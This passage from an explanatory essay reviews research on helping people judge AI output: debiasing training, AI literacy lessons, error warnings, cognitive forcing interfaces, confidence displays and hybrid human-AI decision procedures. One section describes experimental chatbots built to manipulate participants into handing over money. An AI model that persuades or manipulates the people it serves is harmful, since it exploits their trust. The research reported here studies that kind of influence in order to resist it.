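Training in critical thinking helps modestly on average. *Strategies for Teaching Students to Think Critically* (Abrami, Bernard and colleagues, 2015) combined 341 results and found an average improvement of 0.30 standard deviations in general critical-thinking skills, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 62nd percentile. Discussion, work on realistic problems and individual mentoring seemed to help most.

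An average like this mostly reflects tests given soon after teaching. In *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) looked for studies of whether the effects of debiasing training last. They found only 12 that had retested people after at least two weeks, and only one of those had examined transfer to a different kind of task. They concluded that there was not yet enough evidence that such training substantially improves decisions in real life.

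Even experts often fail to carry a skill from one subject to another. Morewedge and colleagues mention that weather forecasters give chances of rain that match how often it rains, but are overconfident on general knowledge questions. Forecasters find out every day whether it rained, but they rarely get such prompt and regular feedback on their other beliefs.

Another obstacle is that people don't notice when a rule applies. Fong and colleagues asked why a traveller who returns to a restaurant after a superb first meal is usually disappointed. Only 5% of students without statistical training suggested that the first meal might have been unusually good by luck. When the traveller instead couldn't read the menu and chose dishes by dropping a pencil on it, 50% mentioned chance, although their explanations were no better. Many students evidently had the idea of chance already but needed a reminder.

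General advice to be sceptical achieves little, partly because it leaves out which situations call for doubt and what to do next. A more specific rule covers both. Someone who hears that a remedy cured most of its users can ask how many people recovered without it, and someone on an unfamiliar website can look up who owns it. Either step may produce information that separates a sound claim from an unsound one, whereas a warning alone makes people more likely to reject claims without giving them any new evidence.

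People also need to practise the rule, because knowing about a bias is different from avoiding it. In Morewedge and colleagues' first experiment, people who watched the video improved from 35 to 69 on a 0 to 100 scale of how well they could recognise and name biases, while people who played the game improved from 36 to 59. But the players showed the larger fall in bias. The game took twice as long and may have been more engaging, so the experiment can't show that practice and feedback caused the larger fall. Still, Leder and colleagues' result also suggests that practice and feedback help, as does the earlier finding that feedback taught people to recognise random grids of dots.

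People can tie a rule too closely to the examples used to teach it. After two weeks, Fong and Nisbett's students were already doing better on familiar kinds of problem than on unfamiliar ones. A student who learns to ask about untreated cases only in medicine lessons may never think to ask the same question about a diet or a business strategy. Sellier and colleagues suggest that the training from their game may have transferred because the game stated each remedy in general terms and had players apply it to several kinds of problem. Nobody has yet tested that explanation by varying the range of problems while keeping the rest of the training the same.

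## Training people to judge AI output

AI literacy means knowing how AI systems work, where they fail and how to use them well. Some lessons in it are a text or a one-line warning, while others have people practise. Research on debiasing suggests that practice should work better, and the few experiments on AI output support this. Those experiments also suggest that training helps most when people can check an answer they doubt.

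### Reading about how ChatGPT works

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave eight maths puzzles to 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. Each puzzle came with a suggested solution from ChatGPT, and four of the solutions were wrong. Before starting, 19 pupils read a text about how ChatGPT works, what mistakes it makes and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real errors. The other 17 read only a short general introduction. The full text took about three and a half minutes longer to read on average.

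| Text | Rejected wrong suggestions | Rejected right suggestions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short introduction | 44% | 19% | 0.7 |
| Full text | 51% | 37% | 0.4 |

Pupils in both groups together accepted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions. The small difference between the groups on these could easily be due to chance, but the increase in rejecting right suggestions was statistically significant. The last column, calculated from the pooled rates, suggests that the text made pupils more suspicious but no more discerning. The apparent fall in d′ could also be due to chance, because there were so few pupils.

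Pupils who rejected a wrong suggestion seldom knew the right answer. When they then chose from four other answers, they picked the correct one 22 times out of 69 (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Yet some of ChatGPT's mistakes were easy to see. In a puzzle about weighing five objects, its working gave one of them a weight of −200 grams, but 19 of the 36 pupils still accepted the answer. Pupils could catch this mistake without understanding LLMs if they were in the habit of reading the working, which the text didn't give them a chance to practise.

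Taking more time did not solve the problem either. Pupils who spent longer on wrong suggestions tended to accept fewer of them, but those who spent longer on correct suggestions tended to reject more of them.

One small study can't show that reading is useless. Puppart and Aru mention an earlier experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which reading a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance on AI. They also note that earlier experiments often used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT.

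### When a warning helps

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to imagine they were clinicians and to sort pictures of tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI gave advice on the first 60 samples. It was right about 50 of them and wrong about the ten with one particular mix of colours, such as 60% dark and 40% light. People then sorted 25 more samples without the AI.

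In the second and third experiments, some participants read beforehand that AI systems "are not infallible" and can make biased or wrong recommendations. The others read only that such systems can help reduce human error. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample the AI got wrong.

| Group | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, no warning | 30% | 28% |
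| Experiment 2, warning | 17% | 14% |
| Experiment 3, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3, warning | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3, warning but never any AI advice | 4% | 6% |

The warning helped in the second experiment, which had 198 participants. In the third, which had 243, it made no significant difference while the AI was on. Across both experiments, the warning lowered the average error rate with the AI from about 32% to about 24%. People who never had the AI misclassified only 4% of these samples, so the warning removed less than a third of the errors the AI added.

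The first experiment, with 175 students, tested how to word information about an AI's accuracy. While the AI was on, students who had read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of the critical samples, compared with 20% for students who had read that 80% were correct and 29% for students who had read neither. Vicente and Matute recommend stressing the risk of error instead of the accuracy. The order of the results fits that advice, but the difference between the two wordings was not statistically significant.

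The students who received no figure estimated afterwards that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%, but they had followed its bad advice more than anyone else.

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, found no benefit from urging people to distrust AI advice. Across four experiments, 131 people either sorted geometric shapes by rules they had to work out from examples, or judged whether pictures were real photographs or AI-generated. They did the task alone in one session and with advice from a mock AI in another. The accuracy of the advice started at about 90%, fell in steps to 45%, and then recovered. All participants learned beforehand that the AI could make mistakes. One group also received instructions to stay cautious and to decide for themselves when to rely on it.

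The cautioned group rejected 56% of the wrong advice and 15% of the right advice, compared with 54% and 14% in the other group. Both groups were therefore about equally good at telling wrong advice from right (d′ of about 1.2). Compared with their own earlier performance without AI, cautioned people lost about as much from wrong advice as the others did and gained slightly less from right advice.

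Participants noticed when the AI got worse. TRR 318, the research centre behind the study, says that their trust fell and did not return to its original level when the advice improved. The article's abstract says that trust rose, but its results section matches the centre's account. Yet by the end, participants performed as well with the advice as they had at the start, which suggests that they had gone back to using it much as before, despite trusting it less.

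### Why the warnings had different effects

The two sets of experiments differed in how well people could check the advice. People judging tissue samples without AI had an error rate of only 4%, so anyone in doubt could settle the matter by looking again. Peters and Scharlau's participants, who judged shapes and faces, had an average d′ of 0.95 when they worked alone, which corresponds to being right about 68% of the time. A second look would often not have helped them.

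Extra suspicion also did almost no harm in the tissue task. In Vicente and Matute's second experiment, people went against correct advice less than 2% of the time with or without the warning. But the Estonian pupils mostly couldn't solve the puzzles, and their suspicion led them to reject right answers. The banner about sycophancy described earlier may have failed for a similar reason, since a person can't easily check who was right in a private quarrel.

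The comparison groups differed too. Vicente and Matute compared people who had read about AI errors with people who had read only favourable information. Peters and Scharlau's groups both knew that the AI could be wrong, so their experiments tested only whether urging caution adds anything to that knowledge. The simulated medical AI also always failed on the same kind of sample, so an attentive person could notice the pattern, whereas the mock AI's errors were random.

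No experiment has varied these features one at a time. How easily people can check the AI's output is probably the most important, because it also explains the result with the Estonian pupils. But it doesn't explain why people in Vicente and Matute's third experiment still misclassified nearly a third of the samples on which the AI was wrong, even though the task was easy and the warning was clear.

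Timing may also matter. Peters and Scharlau gave their instruction once, at the start, but they cite a study in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen did reduce over-reliance.

### Errors that remain after the AI is gone

The last column of the table above shows that people who had worked with the biased AI kept making its particular mistake after it was turned off, even though the rule for sorting the samples had not changed. The same researchers had reported this effect in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), where 100 people who had received the AI's advice later made more of its errors than 99 people who had worked alone throughout.

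The effect also extended to new cases. In the third experiment of *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, the final phase included samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no correct answer. People who had used the AI classified these samples in the direction of its bias more often than people who had not. Participants received no feedback after the practice trials, so they may have used the AI's labels to guess where the boundary lay.

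Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning protects people from taking on the bias. In the second experiment it did. After the AI was off, the error rate was 14% for warned people and 28% for unwarned people. The third experiment gives weaker evidence, because the difference between warned and unwarned people after the AI was off, 15% against 24%, was not significant. Unwarned people did make significantly more errors than people who had never used the AI, and warned people did not, but those comparisons don't directly test the effect of the warning. The warning did not clearly change how people classified the evenly mixed samples in either experiment.

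The final phase followed immediately, so nobody knows whether people would still make the AI's errors a week later. If they would, the finding matters for laws such as the European Union's AI Act, which requires human supervision of AI in high-risk uses, because a supervisor who has picked up a system's bias will be less likely to notice it.

### Practice in a classroom

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop for pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French middle school. The pupils learned how LLMs produce text and why a fluent answer may be wrong, and discussed common faults in AI answers. Small groups then received a goal and a draft prompt (the request a user types into a chatbot). They predicted whether the prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and, if necessary, rewrote the prompt or asked a follow-up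 question.

Two days later, 76 pupils from the workshop and 40 who had not attended it used a chatbot to help them solve six science problems that had not come up in the workshop. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Three of the prompts left out information that the chatbot needed, and nobody told the pupils this.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 66.7% | 51.5% |
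| Accepted a good prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The largest change was in follow-up questions. Pupils may also have become better at telling good prompts from poor ones, but the difference in d′ (0.53 with the workshop, 0.28 without) could be due to chance. There is better evidence that they judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. Pupils in both groups were more accurate about answers to good prompts than about answers to poor ones, and the workshop widened that gap. But to protect the pupils' privacy, Clerc and colleagues didn't collect the conversations, so they had to infer the quality of each answer from the prompt.

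The workshop may also have taught pupils what to do when they had doubts. Pupils without the workshop scored about four points out of 20 lower when they replaced a good prompt with their own than when they accepted one. Workshop pupils scored no lower when they replaced one. Follow-up questions were associated with better final answers only among workshop pupils. This suggests that they asked better questions, but nobody can check this without seeing the conversations.

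These results are encouraging, but the study design was weak. The school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed in science ability from the start. The analysis also treated pupils as independent even though classmates share teachers and lessons, which can make a difference between groups look more certain than it is. About a quarter of the pupils who attended the workshop (27) missed the test. If keener pupils were more likely to take it, that alone could explain a gain of one point in 20.

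The test also does not show how well pupils would catch false statements. Poor prompts mostly led to vague or incomplete answers, and Clerc and colleagues say the workshop did not cover checking facts against outside sources. A natural next step would be to test a workshop that mixes right and wrong answers and gives immediate feedback, which Shaw and Nave combined with payment.

Clerc and colleagues also asked pupils about their attitudes to AI and their understanding of it. The answers had almost no relation to how well pupils did on the problems (a correlation of 0.01), so anyone who judges a course only by such a questionnaire may learn little about what its students can do.

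### Playing the part of a language model

LLMimic is an online tutorial, about 15 minutes long, in which people go through an LLM's training as if they were the model. They first choose likely next words, then imitate sample answers, and finally pick whichever of two acceptable answers a scoring system rates higher. An on-screen score changes with each choice. Some examples show how a model can come to produce stereotypes, emotional appeals and manipulative messages.

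Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, compared the LLMimic tutorial with a video about the history of AI. The 274 participants then talked with a chatbot that tried to persuade them to donate to a charity, hand over money for no good reason, or choose a particular hotel. People who had used the tutorial rated their own AI literacy higher than those who had watched the video (55.2 versus 51.4, on a scale that runs to 70). Their odds of being persuaded were also 42% lower, which would mean, for example, a fall in probability from 50% to about 37%. This estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be close to zero.

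LLMimic therefore seems to have changed hypothetical choices as well as self-reports. The researchers asked participants to act as if real money would leave their accounts, but participants knew it wouldn't. The two changes appear unconnected, because people with higher literacy ratings were no harder to persuade. Something else in the tutorial, such as the examples of manipulation, may have made participants harder to persuade.

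Fan and colleagues see signs that people became more discerning. Among those who agreed to pay, people who had used the LLMimic tutorial gave more to the charity ($72 on average, compared with $63) and less to the chatbot that had no good reason to ask ($43, compared with $61). But these averages exclude everyone who refused, and the tutorial may have changed who agreed.

Persuasion fell in all three situations, including the appeal for the charity, and Fan and colleagues accept that the tutorial may make people resist good causes as well as bad ones. People who had used the tutorial also rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful than people who hadn't. This casts doubt on whether they had become more discerning, because the chatbot steered people towards "featured" hotels and relied heavily on what the researchers classed as biased information.

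### Spotting AI origin is a different skill

Other training teaches people to recognise AI-generated content. This helps against fake profiles and forged photographs, but it doesn't help people judge a chatbot's answer, which they already know is AI-generated. Knowing whether AI made something also doesn't establish whether it is accurate, since an LLM can write an accurate article and a genuine photograph can have a false caption.

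Short training can improve the detection of synthetic faces. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) spent about five minutes showing people typical flaws, such as strange hair or the wrong number of teeth. People with ordinary face recognition caught 31% of the synthetic faces without training and 51% with it. For people with exceptional face recognition, the figures were 41% and 64%. Even after training, the ordinary group caught only about as many as they would have by guessing at random. The training will also lose its value as image generators stop making these mistakes.

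People seem to learn to recognise AI-written text through experience alone. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people to read 300 articles and say whether a person or an AI system had written each one. The majority verdict of five frequent users was wrong about only one article, although they had received no special training or feedback. Five people are a small and possibly unusual group. They relied on signs such as the words AI systems favour, formality and a lack of originality. None of those signs shows whether a statement is true, so people who are expert at recognising AI text can still be poor at judging its accuracy.

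People may be persuaded by a message even when they know for certain that it comes from an AI system. Fan and colleagues cite experiments in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not reliably make them less persuasive.

### Does using AI teach judgement or replace it?

Frequent use may teach people to recognise AI writing, but the evidence so far suggests that it doesn't teach them to do the tasks they use AI for, or even to judge the results. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in all. In the first two, people solved fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar and some without. The AI had the solution to each problem, so users could get a correct answer just by asking. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

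| | Solved without AI | Skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, had used AI | 57% | 20% |
| Experiment 1, never had AI | 73% | 11% |
| Experiment 2, had used AI | 71% | 10% |
| Experiment 2, never had AI | 77% | 7% |

The first experiment exaggerated the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass this test by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 41 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it, so more of the weaker participants stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a test given before the AI was available. The gap in problems solved shrank from 16 percentage points to six, which was still statistically significant, while the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

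How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had the AI said they mainly asked it for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems without it. The 27% who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had the AI. The groups had done about equally well on the earlier test, but people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been more willing to make an effort.

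Liu and colleagues suggest that AI leads people to expect immediate answers, and so to give up sooner. They report the same pattern in a third experiment, on reading comprehension. Missed practice could also explain much of the result with fractions. People without AI had just worked through 11 or 12 problems and had seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake, while people who copied the answers had done little arithmetic. Those who copied may have failed to improve, without losing any ability. Their pay also didn't depend on their answers, so they had little reason to persist.

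People didn't have to spot an AI error in any of these problems. The results still matter for judging AI output because, in the experiments on warnings, doubt was most useful to people who could do the task themselves. Someone who never practises fractions will find it harder to notice when a chatbot gets one wrong.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025), by Rani, Danry and colleagues at MIT, tracked for four weeks how well 67 people could tell real news from fake. Participants classified news items, each a headline with a picture, discussed their verdicts with an AI system, and then judged new items alone. Their accuracy rose by 21% on average with the AI's help, but by the fourth week their accuracy on new items without it had fallen by 15.3%.

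The study tracked the same people over time, so boredom or harder news items could have contributed to the decline. Comparing them with a similar group that judged the same items for four weeks without AI would show how much of the decline was due to the AI. Even so, the study provides no evidence that a month of discussing the news with an AI system taught people to judge news for themselves.

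## Interfaces that make people think before accepting

Someone who has taken a course on AI may not think of it when a wrong answer appears on the screen. An interface can prompt more thought at that point by delaying the AI's answer, asking for the user's own answer first or showing the AI's confidence level. These designs can change only how hard people think and when they see the AI's answer, not how good they are at the task, so they should help most when people could have found the error on their own.

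### Delaying or hiding the answer

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes users think before they see or accept an AI answer. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, may have to consider another diagnosis before settling on one. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people seldom examine each explanation an AI gives and instead form a general idea of whether the AI is competent.

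Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a lower-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained how well each one matched. On a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the most important ingredient and suggested replacing another one, a mistake people could notice by looking at the picture.

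One forcing design hid the suggestion until the user clicked a button. Another had users answer first and then let them revise their answer. The last made users wait 30 seconds while it displayed a message that the AI was processing the image. Other participants saw the suggestion at once or had no AI. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
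|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than they would have without AI. Accuracy across all the meals hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the suggestion at once and about 67% with forcing. It therefore seems that people also rejected more right suggestions, which cancelled most of the gain. On these rough figures, d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, so people may have become slightly better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, as well as more suspicious.

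Cognitive forcing may burden users less than later accounts suggest. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* describes the most effective designs as often seeming frustrating, complex or cumbersome. In the earlier experiment, people rated the statement "The system was complex" an average of 2.95 out of 5 with forcing and 2.64 when they saw the suggestion immediately. They also liked and trusted the forcing designs slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. There was clearer evidence that people who liked and trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. A company that lets users choose their favourite interface may therefore end up with one that lets more errors through.

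Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2% to 11% among those high in this trait, and from 3% to 6% among those low in it. They conclude that forcing mainly helps people who already like to think. But the difference between the two gains could easily be due to chance, and the groups gained about equally in picking the right ingredient (21 and 17 percentage points). An interface that adapts its help to each user makes sense only if people respond differently, and this experiment can't settle whether they do.

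### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

The experiment found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, so it doesn't show whether answering first works better than waiting. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) examined answering first more closely. In its first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three defendants and judged whether the probability of guilt was high, medium or low. Within each case, the statements all pointed the same way. A fictitious AI's judgments matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

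Half the participants gave their own judgement, then saw the AI's assessment and either confirmed or changed their answer. The rest saw the AI's assessment before giving their own judgement. The table shows how many judged correctly in the case where the AI was wrong.

| | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in their own judgement, with the AI's assessment off the screen | 66% | 37% |
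| Correct when confirming or changing the AI's assessment | 43% | 34% |

People who judged first had a large advantage before they saw the AI's mistake, but most of it disappeared afterwards. The remaining difference, 43% against 34%, could be due to chance. Of the 74 people who judged first, 10 ended up agreeing with the AI and 32 chose "medium", so the mistake left more people unsure than convinced. Their uncertainty was partly reasonable, since the AI had been right twice and nobody had told them how accurate it was.

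A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, gave a similar result. The AI was wrong in three cases, and about 30% of each group got all three right when they could see its assessment. Agudo and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Green and Chen in which people who judged first and then revised were the most accurate, so the order may matter more in some tasks than in others.

Participants in these experiments were much more willing to disagree with the AI than some officials are in practice. Prison staff in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to assess the risk of reoffending, and they disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, according to a report that Agudo and colleagues cite. Only about two in ten of the inmates the system rates as high risk reoffend.

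If seeing a wrong answer spoils a good first judgement, it makes sense to record that first judgement. Agudo and colleagues suggest that people should decide first, the AI should give a second opinion, and someone else should settle any disagreement.

### Combining judgements made separately

Berger and colleagues tested a procedure much like this, which they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI system judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides the case, also without AI advice.

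Let p be the probability that a person is right and q the probability that the AI is right. If everyone's errors are independent, the procedure is right with probability

pq + p²(1 − q) + (1 − p)qp

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right, and where only the AI is right. In the last two cases, the second person must also be right. If p and q are both 80%, the sum is 0.64 + 0.128 + 0.128, or 89.6%.

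The gain depends on people and the AI making different mistakes. Suppose instead that everyone gets certain misleading cases wrong, and that errors on the rest are independent. Each person and the AI are still right in 80 of 100 cases.

| Cases in 100 that everyone gets wrong | Accuracy of the procedure | Cases that need a second person |
|---|---|---|
| None, except by coincidence | 89.6% | 32 |
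| 10 | 86.9% | 18 |
| 20 | 80% | 0 |

In the last row, the person and the AI always agree, even when they are wrong, so combining their judgements adds nothing. People can find agreement reassuring even when it isn't evidence that an answer is correct, for instance when a person and a chatbot have both learned the same mistake from the same website.

People and the AI also need to be about equally accurate. For the hotel reviews described near the start, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. The formula gives about 70%, well below the AI alone, because a second person who is nearly guessing often overrules it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *The hybrid confirmation tree* that the procedure is most likely to beat both people and the AI when their accuracies are similar and their decisions are not too closely correlated. Other research they cite suggests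 that people's decisions tend to resemble other people's more than an AI's, which is a reason to include an AI instead of another person.

Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets, and in every one the procedure was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. When the AI disagreed with the first person and was right, the second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time. That is about twice as often as people accepted correct AI advice that contradicted a decision they had already made.

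The procedure was worse at catching AI errors. When the AI disagreed with the first person and was wrong, the second person rejected its answer 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people receiving advice. Over all cases, the procedure raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 12 when the AI was wrong. If those figures held elsewhere, the procedure would improve accuracy overall whenever the AI was right more than about 53% of the time. But it would be a poor choice where an AI error does far more harm than a human one.

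The comparison also favours the procedure because the procedure used a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, while the alternative used only one person throughout. Berger and colleagues acknowledge the extra work and suggest saving the best experts for the disagreements. They calculated the results by recombining decisions that people had already made without AI. In a hospital that adopted the procedure, doctors might take less care over a first judgement if they knew that someone else would step in.

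### Showing how sure the AI is

In one version of the meal experiment, a message gave the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever that confidence was low. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between this version and the plain suggestion, including in how often people followed wrong answers.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) studied confidence in much more detail. In two experiments, about 1,500 and 2,000 participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct answer and learned after each statement whether they had been right. GPT-4o, without web access, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers calibrated its estimates.

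One display used only three levels, each shown as the average probability for that level.

| Probability shown | Right without seeing it | Right after seeing it | Right if they had always followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 61% | 73% | 76% |
| 57% | 64% | about 64% | 57% |
| 81% | 74% | 78% | 81% |

The display helped when the AI's confidence was fairly high and made almost no difference when it was low. Even with the display, people relied too little on the AI when its confidence was fairly high. They would have done better by following it every time, so they were wrong more often than right when they went against it. When its confidence was low, they did better than the AI would have done alone, so they were right not to follow it every time.

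Across all statements, people were right 68.9% of the time without the AI's prediction, 72.3% with the exact probability and 72.5% with the three levels. A simple display can therefore be as useful as a precise one. Participants saw every level as a number, so this experiment didn't test words such as "likely true", which might work equally well.

People seem to have under-relied on the AI mainly because they were overconfident. Of the statements that people in the first experiment called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. These estimates depend on a statistical model of how people combine their own information with the AI's.

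In Krass's (2025) interview, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*, Moehring describes a study in which more than 225 radiologists received an AI system's assessments of chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than about three-quarters of them, but its assessments did not improve their accuracy on average. They did better when the AI was confident and worse when it was uncertain.

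Moehring says the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also treated its assessment as separate evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they were reading. Suppose a radiologist sees clear signs of pneumonia and the AI gives a probability of 50%. If the AI missed those signs, its uncertainty is no reason to doubt them. Showing the AI's uncertainty can therefore make a good judge less accurate.

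The displayed confidence may be wrong. If an AI shows 90% for statements of which only 60% are true, people who believe the figure will accept too many false ones, and if the figure is too low, they will reject too many true ones. Agarwal and colleagues did not measure these effects, because their participants saw calibrated figures and knew they were calibrated. But the researchers did find that a model's stated confidence can be a poor guide. They had originally calculated GPT-4o's probabilities from how likely it was to produce the word "true" or "false" next, and following those probabilities gave the right verdict 73% of the time. When they asked the model to state a probability instead, accuracy fell to 68%, hardly better than calling every statement true.

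An interface could also show several answers to the same question. A reader who saw the three different dates DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai's birthday would know that at least two were wrong. Matching answers are weaker evidence than they seem, since they come from the same model and may repeat the same mistake.

### When to automate, assist or withhold

A confident prediction can also make people put in less effort. In the fact-checking experiment, people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave a probability of 50%. A person who mostly follows the AI on such cases, and occasionally overrules it for a bad reason, may make the results worse. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for a way to decide which cases a person should judge and what that person should see.

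The method starts with x, the AI's calibrated probability that a statement is true, and V(x), the probability that a person who sees x gives the right verdict. If the AI decides alone, it calls the statement true when x is above 50% and false otherwise, so it is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). Researchers can estimate V from an experiment in which people see every prediction, without modelling how people think.

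- Automation is better when V(x) is below max(x, 1 − x), because people then do worse than the AI would alone.
- Assistance is better when V(x) is at least as high as max(x, 1 − x) and people do better with the exact prediction than with a vaguer one.
- Withholding the exact prediction is better when it makes people less accurate than a vaguer one would.

The last case can arise if confident predictions discourage people from checking. Suppose the law requires a person to decide on every statement, and the AI gives a probability of 50% for half the statements and 90% for the rest. Suppose also that people who see these figures get 60% of the first half right and 80% of the second, an average of 70%. If they would get 75% right when told only the average probability, 70%, it is better to withhold the exact figures. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Dell'Acqua in which people did better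 with less precise AI predictions because they made more effort.

Their own experiment gave no reason to withhold predictions for this purpose. People made less effort when the AI was confident, but this barely affected the quality of their own information. Showing people the exact probability was at least as useful as showing a vaguer one across the whole range. But people did worse than the AI would have done alone when the probability was below 33% or above 69%, so the second experiment tested policies that automated roughly those cases.

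| Who decides | Share of verdicts that were right |
|---|---|
| Person, without the prediction | 68.9% |
| Person, with the prediction | 72.3% |
| AI | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise a person without the prediction | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise a person with the prediction | 74.9% |

Dividing the work between people and the AI gave the best results, but showing people the AI's prediction on the uncertain cases added almost nothing. An organisation could withhold the prediction in those cases with little loss of accuracy, which would at least let people form their own view. The results also support the method, because predictions based on the first experiment were within 1.6 percentage points of the actual accuracy for every policy.

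If errors were independent, the formula for the hybrid confirmation tree would give about 79% accuracy on this task, better than any policy in the table. The real accuracy would probably be lower, because the statements the AI was confident about also tended to be slightly easier for people. The tree would also require a second person in about 41% of cases. No one has compared the two approaches directly.

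People have less to add when the AI is better. A 2026 revision of the paper estimates what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access, replaced GPT-4o. Sol alone was right on 86.4% of a sample of statements. The best policy would still give people about 14% of the cases, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people saw every prediction and made every decision, accuracy would fall to 83%. These estimates assume that people would respond to a given probability from Sol just as they did to one from GPT-4o, which nobody has tested. When the researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors, 12 involved wrong or ambiguous labels in the answer key.

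The rule counts all mistakes equally, but a hospital may reasonably keep a doctor on cases where the AI is right slightly more often if the AI's mistakes are more dangerous. Agarwal and colleagues show that the method can handle other goals if someone can measure them. The method also needs calibrated predictions. If an AI reported 90% confidence on cases where it was right only 60% of the time, the rule would automate those cases even if people could do better, and nobody would be looking at them. Sending a random sample of automated cases to people who haven't seen the AI's answers would help reveal this failure.

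## Tools that make AI output easier to check

A person who reviews one of those sampled cases still has to decide how much work to put into checking it, as does anyone who reads an AI answer. Some tools make checking quicker, and others show the reader where to look.

### When checking is worth the cost

Let p be the probability that an answer contains an error that the reader would otherwise miss and that a check would catch. Let L be the loss if the error gets through, and C the cost of the check in time, effort or money. Checking pays on average when

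pL > C

Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot how late she can cancel a hotel booking. The chatbot gets 20% of such questions wrong, and reading the hotel's terms would expose three-quarters of the errors, so the chance that reading them catches an error (p) is 15%. Reading the terms takes ten minutes, which she values at $5. If a wrong answer would cost her $100 (L), reading the terms prevents an average loss of $15 (pL), so she should read them. If a wrong answer would cost her only $20, reading prevents an average loss of $3, so she should accept the answer unchecked.

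A tool that lowers C can make checking worthwhile even with $20 at stake. For example, a link to the right paragraph might cut the reading to one minute, or $0.50. A tool can also show where p is high. Suppose software marked a quarter of the chatbot's answers as doubtful, and these contained three-quarters of the errors. Then 60% of the marked answers would be wrong, but only about 7% of the unmarked ones. With $20 at stake and no link, pL would be $9 for a marked answer and $1 for an unmarked one, so she should check only the marked answers.

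People can misjudge all three quantities. A fluent answer makes p seem smaller than it is. If the loss falls on somebody else, such as a patient, the reader has too little reason to check. A poor check can also lead people to reject right answers, and C should include that harm.

### When explanations help

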